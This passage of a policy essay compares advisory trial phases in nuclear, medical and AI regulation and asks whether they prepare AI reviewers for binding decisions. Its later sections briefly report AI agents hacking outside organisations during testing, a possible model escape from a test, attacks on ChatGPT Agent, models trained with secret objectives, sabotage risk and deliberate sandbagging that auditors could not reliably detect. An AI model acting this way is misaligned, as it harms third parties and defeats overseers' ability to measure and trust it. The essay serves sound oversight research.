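| April 2025 | The Commission grants the licence |

The vendor review took a little over three years, and the licence application took about two and a half. The two overlapped by several months, so reviewers could use what they had just learned about the design. This is closer to the flight-training experiment, where students moved between trainer and aircraft, than to a long trial phase followed by a complete switch.

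The practice was also very realistic, since the staff examined the same type of reactor for the same regulator under the same technical requirements. They found no fundamental barrier to licensing but asked for more work in some areas, including severe accidents. This gave them practice at technical analysis and at a limited form of judging sufficiency, since a design can have no fundamental barrier to licensing and still be far from ready to build.

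The licence application raised questions that the vendor review had left open or could not have settled. The applicant was now the future operator, and staff had to consider a particular site, its foundations and the operator's organisation. One technical question was how independent the reactor's two ways of shutting down are, since both insert the same control rods. Groups opposed to the project argued at the hearings that the design was too incomplete for a licence. Staff deal mainly with a designer who wants their advice during a vendor review, but at a hearing they have to explain their recommendation in public while others try to show that it is wrong.

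Because parts of the design were unfinished, the Commission granted the licence with three hold points. The company needs further permission before it installs the reactor building's foundation, before it installs the reactor vessel, and before it begins testing systems without fuel. The Commission delegated these permissions to a senior official on its staff. Some judgements that had been advisory during the vendor review therefore gained legal force in stages.

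An AI regulator could use a similar arrangement. It might let a developer release a model to a few hundred testers, then to paying customers, and only later give the model internet access, with a decision before each step. Reviewers would make several binding decisions in one case, and a mistaken first approval would do less damage than a mistaken approval of the whole release. The arrangement works only if the regulator can stop a project at a later step, which is harder once a company has poured concrete or signed up customers.

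One reactor is not enough evidence that the vendor review made licensing faster. Darlington had held a licence to prepare the site since 2012, so much of the work on the location was already done. Canadian and US regulators also shared some of their technical work on the BWRX-300. The same regulator employs the staff for both kinds of review, so many of them already had years of experience with binding work on Canada's existing reactors, and the vendor review probably taught them more about the BWRX-300 than about how to review.

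That may be the greatest benefit of an early review for experienced regulators. Frontier AI has few experienced regulators, so its reviewers would have to learn both how the systems work and how to review them during an advisory phase.

Canada's staff have also reviewed more varied material than health assessors, with designs for reactors cooled by water, gas, molten salt and liquid metal. But the BWRX-300 was the first of these small reactors to receive a construction licence, so it is the first for which anyone could compare early advice with a final decision. Designs that dropped out may have had faults that the staff noticed, or their owners may have run out of money.

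### Britain's more formal early review

The United Kingdom also reviews reactor designs before a licence application, in a process called Generic Design Assessment. It too is voluntary and doesn't replace a site licence or permission to build, but it ends in a formal verdict. If the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is satisfied, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation, and the Environment Agency issues a similar statement on environmental matters. ONR also decides later whether to grant the site licence, so its inspectors know they may have to stand by their early judgement.

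Nuclear design assessment gives reviewers practice at withholding approval. In the assessment of the EPR, the French design now under construction at Hinkley Point C, inspectors objected in 2009 that the control and safety systems relied too heavily on computers that might fail together. The designers added a backup that works without software. At the end of 2011 the regulators still gave only interim acceptance, with a list of 31 issues to resolve. They gave full acceptance a year later.

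Another design, Westinghouse's AP1000, received interim acceptance at the same time, with 51 issues still to resolve. Westinghouse then paused the process and did not obtain full acceptance until 2017. The interim verdict had no legal force, but everyone could see from it that the design wasn't yet good enough, and the company had to decide whether fixing it was worth the money.

The British review requires more of its reviewers than the Canadian one. They have to say whether the safety case is sufficient, identify what is missing, and decide later whether the designer has supplied it. Canadian staff can report that they found no fundamental barrier and leave many details to the licensing stage. An advisory AI body could copy the British approach by rating each safety case as acceptable, acceptable once the developer has fixed certain problems, or unacceptable.

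Even when the British regulators fully accept a design, they record "assessment findings" for the future operator to resolve during detailed design, construction or commissioning. This lets them finish a review while some questions are still open, but it also lets them postpone hard ones. Judging whether the early verdicts were sound would require separating the matters that inspectors deliberately left for later from those they should have caught.

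There are few completed cases to learn from. Of the four large reactors that ONR had accepted by 2022, only the EPR has gone on to construction in Britain, more because of money and politics than because of inspectors' findings. ONR's inspectors also had experience regulating working power stations, so their performance on the EPR doesn't show what people with only advisory experience would do.

### A software pilot without enough software

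The FDA's pilot dealt with medical software, which companies update far more often than they change a pacemaker. The agency's rules date from a time when most devices stayed the same for years. In 2017 the FDA proposed to look first at the company. If a developer showed that it made and monitored its software well, it could bring some later products to market after a shorter review, or none for those with the lowest risk. The developer would then send the agency data on how its products performed in use.

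More than 100 companies applied to join the Software Precertification Pilot, and the FDA chose nine. The nine included Apple, Samsung and Roche, as well as smaller organisations such as Pear Therapeutics and the non-profit Tidepool.

Reviewers practised an "excellence appraisal", in which they examined how a company handled patient safety, product quality, cybersecurity and similar matters. They also practised a streamlined review, in which they assessed a product with less paperwork than usual, on the assumption that the company had already shown it was reliable. The FDA planned to compare the streamlined review with ordinary reviews, including some it had already completed, to find out whether the shorter version missed anything. Somryst, Pear's program for treating insomnia, went through the pilot and the normal process at the same time, and the FDA cleared it in 2020 under the existing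 law.

The comparison was a good idea because it let reviewers check their conclusions against an ordinary FDA review. An ordinary review isn't necessarily correct, but reviewers would have learned something immediately if a streamlined review had missed a fault in the full file. The pilot never had the many pairs of reviews it needed, covering both good and bad software.

In its final report, published in September 2022, the FDA explained that participation was voluntary and that it couldn't require companies to provide more information than existing law demanded. It also had to fit any product in the pilot into an existing legal route to the market. These limits left it with few suitable products and only nine companies, too few to show whether the approach worked. The FDA concluded that such a system would need a change in the law. Several US senators, including Elizabeth Warren, had questioned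 the agency's legal authority for the pilot as early as 2018.

Congress has not created the system, so no binding phase followed. The FDA's software reviewers made ordinary binding decisions throughout the pilot and returned to making only those when it ended. The case therefore provides no evidence on whether skills from an advisory phase carry over to binding decisions. The nine companies were also volunteers selected by the FDA, and a company with poor methods had little reason to apply. Even with more products, reviewers would have had few chances to tell a bad developer from a good one.

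The pilot also mixed up judging a company's management with judging its products, and AI proposals could easily do the same. How well a company is run does not determine whether a particular product is safe. A reviewer who spent two years appraising AI developers' safety policies would have learned to recognise good management, but would have had much less practice at deciding whether a particular model's safety case is sufficient.

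### How close the practice was, and how much there was

| Trial phase | How close the practice was to the later task | Number and variety of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| EUnetHTA 21 | same methods and many of the same bodies, but only the first step for medicines | two full device assessments, no developer submissions for medicines |
| Canadian vendor design review | same reactor type and regulator, but less detail and no public opposition | many kinds of reactor, one construction licence by April 2025 |
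| UK Generic Design Assessment | same regulator and a formal verdict, but no particular site | four large reactors accepted by 2022, one under construction |
| FDA software pilot | partly a different task, since reviewers also judged companies | nine chosen volunteers, few products |

The British review came closest to binding work, because reviewers had to give a verdict and kept returning to unresolved issues until the designer had dealt with them. It also took four or five years per reactor. AI developers replace their models within months, so a body that spent that long on each safety case would be reviewing systems that were no longer in use. A much shorter review could still keep the useful features, which are the verdict and the list of conditions.

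Realistic trial reviews are also hard to run in large numbers. Nuclear reviewers had detailed designs from companies that meant to build them, but each review took years, so an inspector might see only a few in a career. Health assessors could run short exercises on three medicines because they left out the developer's evidence, which is the hardest part to review. A trial phase for AI could combine the two approaches by giving each reviewer one or two complete safety cases and a larger number of short exercises, some with known faults.

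Developers' motives explain much of the difference in how many submissions each trial phase received. A reactor designer gains from an early review because it helps to attract customers and because a late objection from the regulator could be very expensive. For a drug company, a pilot assessment meant extra work on a medicine that the EMA was already reviewing, and a critical joint report might have weakened the company's position in price negotiations. The companies in the FDA pilot hoped for easier reviews later, but these depended on a law that nobody could promise.

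The health regulation changed those motives without giving joint assessors the power to refuse a medicine. In two years of voluntary piloting, no developer submitted a medicine for a full assessment. In the first year and a half of compulsory assessment, reviewers started work on 18 medicines. Requiring submission was enough to bring in real cases, including some with serious gaps. This supports Buhl and colleagues' suggestion of compulsory submission without penalties for AI. Reviewers would see both weak and strong submissions, but they would still need someone to tell them which were which.

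## What AI safety reviewers have practised so far

Governments have had their own teams for testing frontier models since late 2023. These teams do advisory work, as do the outside experts who review companies' risk assessments. How well this work prepares them for binding review depends partly on whether they face a deadline, have to reach a verdict, hear back from the developer and later learn whether they were right.

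| Activity | Deadline | Verdict | Developer's reply | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before release | usually the developer's launch date | findings, but no decision on release | mostly private | quick for security flaws, slow for estimates of danger |
| Joint tests by several countries | an agreed schedule | none | rarely needed | countries compare results |
| Outside review of a company's risk assessment | the company's publication or launch date | an opinion on the method or conclusion | sometimes public | rare |
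| EU compliance dialogues | none made public | none made public | private | none made public |
| EU information requests | a date in each request | none by mid-October 2026 | a written answer | too early |

### Government testing

CAISI, the testing centre in the US Department of Commerce, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Developers often gave it versions of their models with reduced safeguards, which let its staff measure what a model could do instead of how often it refused. The centre has shared most of the results only with the developers.

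In one published example, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024. The American team gave o1 40 public cybersecurity challenges, of which it solved 18 (45 percent). The best earlier model in the comparison solved 14 (35 percent). The two institutes called their findings preliminary and did not say whether OpenAI should release the model. Reviewers making a binding decision would have had to decide whether four more solved challenges mattered.

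Testers get much better feedback when they look for security flaws. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. An outsider who combined them with another attack could have taken control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed both within one business day, so the testers learned almost immediately that they had been right. Kahneman and Klein consider this kind of feedback necessary for expert intuition. Testers who conclude that a model would give a would-be terrorist only slight help get no such confirmation or correction.

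Developers' launch dates give testers practice at working to a deadline, though some of these deadlines are unreasonable. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine a new OpenAI model, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. One anonymous GPT-4 tester recalled that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. This is a single recollection, and methods have improved since, but if that delay is typical, the 30 days in Hassabis's plan could be too short even for a very good reviewer.

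Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no legal power to stop a release, had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. Its staff have also helped write sketches of safety cases, which is closer to the work a licensing body would do. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that monitoring and restrictions would prevent a model used inside a company from leaking data. Other sketches cover a model that lacks dangerous hacking skills and a model that its developer trained to be honest.

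Writing a safety case sketch makes people work out which claims need evidence. But these sketches dealt with hypothetical systems, so nobody had to accept or reject them. In the transfer research, practice at writing code did little to improve people's ability to evaluate it. Drafting safety cases may likewise prepare people less well to judge them than it appears to.

National institutes have also tested models together. In the first exercise, in 2024, teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore examined Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered other languages and AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Europe's insurance supervisors never compared their judgements of a common case in this way during their trial phase. But the AI institutes compared test scores, and institutes that agree on a score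 can still disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release.

### An outside review of an open model

Outside experts sometimes examine a developer's argument as well as its model. They did so in a well-documented review of gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) OpenAI published in August 2025. Anyone can download and retrain such a model, and the developer can't take it back, so OpenAI retrained the model itself to see how dangerous a hostile user could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

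OpenAI gave a description of this method and its results to METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), the biosecurity group SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. These three outside reviewers assessed whether the tests supported the conclusion that even a retrained gpt-oss stayed below the danger level OpenAI calls "High". OpenAI decided whether to release the model.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as highly urgent. According to the model card, the safety document that OpenAI published with the model, the company acted on 11 of the recommendations, including nine of the urgent ones. It clarified its assumptions about an attacker's money and expertise, added training data on fixing failed laboratory procedures, and tried a stronger setup for some of the cybersecurity tests. It also used a new test with questions the model could not have seen and replaced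 an outdated virology test with the current version.

OpenAI rejected the other three urgent recommendations and published its reasons:

| What reviewers wanted | Why OpenAI declined |
|---|---|
| a stronger setup in all the tests, allowing several attempts at each task | it had already run some such tests and expected little gain from repeating the rest |
| dropping one biology test from the criteria for "High", because it captured practical troubleshooting poorly | the test gave a useful signal, and changing the criteria just before release was out of scope |
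| allowing for refusals when comparing open and closed models | earlier experiments had found that refusals made little difference |

The review was good practice at technical analysis. The reviewers had to find where a test could understate the danger, and by ranking their recommendations they also practised part of judging whether evidence is sufficient. The developer took the ranking seriously, acting on nine of the 12 urgent recommendations but only two of the other ten. Some of the changes only clarified wording, though, so the count is a poor measure of how much the evidence improved.

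The reviewers got less practice at the later parts of the job. They did not have to decide whether the three rejected recommendations were serious enough to hold up the release, or defend that decision against the company. The second rejection was partly about timing, which shows how late the review came. A regulator that wanted to change the criteria would have to raise the matter months earlier or be ready to delay a launch.

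OpenAI's acceptance of a recommendation also does not prove that the reviewers were right. A company may make a cheap change to satisfy a critic, or reject a sound criticism because acting on it would be expensive. In this case, others can check whether the reviewers were right, because the weights are public and any capable laboratory can repeat the retraining with better methods. For a closed model, outsiders would need the developer's permission.

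In October 2025, METR did a broader review of a report by Anthropic on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. Judging a developer's overall argument is closer to what a licensing body does, but agreeing with the developer is easier than disagreeing. A published review concluding that a model should not be in use would be a harder test for both the reviewers and the developer.

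### Europe's year without enforcement

Buhl and colleagues suggested an interim arrangement with compulsory duties but no penalties, and the European Union has come closest to it. From August 2025, its AI Act imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers, could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026.

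During that year, companies developing the most advanced models had to notify the Commission and to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These include large-scale harm from cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, and loss of control over a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the AI Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them to improve how they handled these risks. The AI Office also built up the structures and skills it would need for enforcement. Most of these companies had signed a code of practice on how to comply.

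The companies knew when the Office's powers would begin and that the same staff would use them, so, like insurers before Solvency II, they had a reason to take the discussions seriously. The staff probably learned a good deal about how each company tests its models and which documents it keeps. But the Commission has given no figures on how many faults the staff found or how often companies changed their practices, so outsiders can't judge how much anyone learned.

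The dialogues also continued after the Commission's powers took effect. The Commission calls them its "first tool of choice" and expected to intensify them, using its powers only where talking is not enough. This lets staff alternate between advisory and binding work, as the student pilots alternated between trainer and aircraft. But staff could also settle every difficult case in conversation, as British insurance supervisors did with firms that were not ready, and get little practice at making binding decisions.

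The law also lets reviewers avoid a contested decision. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that a company under investigation can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and that the Commission can make these legally binding and close the matter. That may be the quickest way to make a model safer. Reviewers would still need to judge whether the commitments were sufficient, but they wouldn't have to defend a finding that the company had broken the law.

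### The first requests for information

The AI Act lets developers release a model without the Commission's approval. The AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and finally require changes. In the most serious cases it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn. If the Office does nothing, the model stays on the market, so its default is the same as the patent examiner's.

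The Office took the first of these steps, requesting information from companies, within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, though Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Office asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues.

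Companies that had stayed out of the advisory phase were among the first to receive formal letters. This partly addresses the sceptic's worry that developers will withdraw when the questions get awkward. They have less reason to withdraw if the reviewer will soon be able to write to them again with more authority. The first enforcement work also included many cases of companies failing to publish a summary, which is easier to establish than whether their safety tests were good enough.

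These requests may have been less binding than the word "enforcement" suggests. They were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes requests for information as legally binding in general, but explains that under another part of the Act, a company need not answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. A request by formal decision has more force. The AI Office may be starting with the milder form so that it can escalate later.

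Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, found the Office's approach before August "very cooperative" and thinks it "has done its homework". His view is mild evidence that a year of dialogue helped staff work out what to ask. But he sells compliance help, so he has some reason to present the regulator as formidable. Nobody outside the Office has compared its requests with those that inexperienced staff would have written.

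A harder case followed in October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relays the story, the Commission asked for detailed information because it considered what the companies had volunteered insufficient. It had not yet found a breach or imposed a sanction.

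The incidents happened while the companies were testing their models, and the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Some experts therefore think the Act doesn't apply. A Commission official argued that it can apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. If a company contests this, the AI Office's staff will have to defend their authority before they defend any technical finding. The dialogues can't have given them much practice at that, because companies had no need to dispute the legal basis for them.

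### Access and staff

The AI Office also needs access to the models it is supposed to judge. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP story from October 2026, reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's model Mythos after the United States restricted its export. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* adds that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to negotiate for access. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. A reviewer who waits that long may test a model that its developer has already replaced.

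The AI Office has around 125 staff, and Christoph describes the unit that supervises the most advanced models as small. He cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can also get outside help from a lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced in August. But Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, and companies and governments are looking for the same people.

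He compares the Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. That team opened formal proceedings against X within months of the duties taking effect. It was larger than the Office, and its members had years of experience enforcing competition law. Their experience with binding work seems to have helped them act quickly, though none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. An AI office could hire people who have fought a contested case on any subject and pair them with technical experts.

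Skilled staff can also be told not to use their skills. An EU official acknowledged to AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. That hesitation would raise the threshold for acting, regardless of how many faults EU reviewers found.

### Improvised decisions in the United States

American reviewers have come closer to deciding whether a model may go on sale, but without rules for doing so. After the government restricted Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order in June 2026, the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that there was no established protocol for this. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, first limited GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners. It released the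 model to the public in July after negotiations and tests with the Commerce Department.

Testing GPT-5.6 must have felt quite different from an ordinary advisory evaluation, because the release of a product worth billions was waiting on the outcome. The testers faced time pressure and a motivated developer, and a decision followed their work. But it's not public what standard they applied, or whether their findings or the negotiations settled the matter. Without a written standard, nobody, including the testers, can later say whether the decision was correct, so the episode may have taught them more about working under pressure than about judging whether a model is safe.

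A more orderly process had begun on 2 June with an executive order on frontier AI. Under the order, national security agencies are to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and identify "covered frontier models" that exceed a classified threshold. Developers who take part then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had completed the resulting framework on time. The framework covers only cybersecurity, and companies may decline to take part.

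Reviewers give a kind of verdict here when they decide whether a model counts as covered, but that decision concerns how capable the model is, not whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and makes the final determination, so no outside expert can catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the models before the agencies make the final decision.

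That proposal would also let two teams compare their judgements of the same model, even if both must keep the details secret. For now, outsiders can't contribute much. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had still not published the framework in September.

### A testing centre that loses its people

CAISI's experience will help later reviewers only if the centre keeps its staff and records. In 2026 it lost two directors within months. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the first left within days of being hired because he had once worked for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. The centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent head in November.

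Head Topics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, a reprint of an Associated Press story, describes further departures and puts the centre's annual budget at $10 million, even less than the figure Third Way gives. The centre's British counterpart receives about eight times as much. The US centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

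Secrecy leaves fewer outsiders able to point out what the centre's staff missed, as it does with the inspectors of American audit firms. Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry.

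In the accountability experiments, people who knew what their audience wanted tended to conform to it. An evaluator who reports to an office known to prefer fast releases is in a similar position, even if the office never interferes. If the centre later receives binding powers, it may still have its name and test software, but few of the people who learned from its advisory years.

### State laws and outside assessors

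The American states have chosen to require disclosure from AI developers rather than approval of their models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Developers can be fined for breaking the law, but they don't have to hire an outside auditor or get the state's permission to release a model.

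*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) uses its title to describe California's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the claims. The paper reports that California's law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and concludes that California needs to strengthen its supply of people who can evaluate AI systems. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026).

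These laws should give outside readers more information, including incident reports that could show whether an earlier assessment was wrong. Most reviews lack such a later check. The laws are less useful for learning how to reach a verdict, because a state official can check compliance without judging whether the safety measures are adequate.

A law requiring outside audits would give evaluators more practice, but it could recreate the problem in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can currently limit what independent evaluators see or stop working with them. In the voluntary safety pact of September 2026, President Trump asked leading AI companies to police themselves, and by November his administration hadn't said how it would monitor whether they did.

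### Whether to start with the power to refuse

Hassabis and Amodei disagree about when reviewers should get legal powers. Hassabis models his proposed standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American brokerage industry funds and which works under federal supervision. The body would test models for deception and for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. Most of its board members would be independent of the industry. He wanted it running before the end of 2026.

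Amodei's agency would have the power to block releases from the start, like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they can carry passengers. Axios also describes a third plan, from OpenAI's Sam Altman, for a US-led international body that would certify companies and countries. All three men run companies that already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a demanding review, which smaller competitors would find harder.

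The case for Amodei's order rests mainly on the danger in the meantime, but his order would also give reviewers practice at the actual decision, on real cases that developers would have to submit. Health assessors in Europe received no developer submissions for medicines until submission became compulsory. The case for Hassabis's order is that early mistakes would do less harm while nobody yet knows which tests work. His plan leaves open who decides when the tests are good enough to become compulsory, and a body that received only easy models could reach that point without having learned to refuse one. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepts the pragmatic reasons for starting with a voluntary system but told Kahn that it needs "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one.

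Other critics think the order matters less than what reviewers are able to do. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements, so evaluators can assess only what they are allowed to see. They add that no institution has evaluated frontier models at scale and that much of the necessary talent works for the companies. They recommend tying the companies' funding to guaranteed access, building stable careers for evaluators, and stating plainly that early results deserve only provisional confidence.

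Staff capacity limits both plans. Suppose a body has two teams, and each needs 30 days to review a model. Together they can complete about 24 reviews a year. If developers submit 40 models in a year, the body will not have enough staff to review 16 of them properly. An agency with Amodei's powers would have to block those 16, let them through, or hurry all 40 reviews. Under Hassabis's plan, the body would discover the shortage before it had legal consequences, but it would face the same choice once review became compulsory.

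FINRA's record also suggests that reviewers may not use a power once they have it. FINRA gained the authority to label high-risk brokerage firms "restricted" to warn investors. Kahn reports that it labelled no firms in the first year, while the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms in investor disputes, and FINRA may have had information that SLCG lacked. But inexperience is unlikely to explain why FINRA didn't use the label, because its staff had years of experience with binding decisions. Critics blame FINRA's dependence on the firms it supervises.

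### Scores for the reviewers

This activity has produced many scores for models but very few for the people who review them. Two experiments, however, have tested teams of evaluators on deliberately planted problems. In one, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret objective, then gave four teams three days to find it. The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only use the model as a customer would.

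Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of ability, but the result is consistent with the complaint that evaluators can judge only what developers show them. It also shows that a realistic exercise can combine a planted fault, a deadline and a known answer. However, the teams knew there was a fault to find, whereas reviewers of an ordinary safety case don't know whether there is one and may stop looking too soon or object to something harmless.

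The second experiment came closer to measuring how well reviewers can tell models apart. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability on tests. Another team tried to identify those models but could not reliably distinguish them from the honest ones, and some of its methods raised false alarms. The reviewers were skilled and had good access, so their difficulty probably came more from the available methods than from the lack of legal consequences.

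Neither experiment required a verdict on a complete safety case, compared experienced reviewers with newcomers, or followed the same people into binding work. An agency could add the missing comparisons cheaply by giving its staff a few closed cases with known faults each year, starting before it receives any legal powers. The AI Office's first year of dialogues has already passed, so it can use scores collected now to track how its reviewers develop under enforcement, but not to measure how much they improved beforehand.
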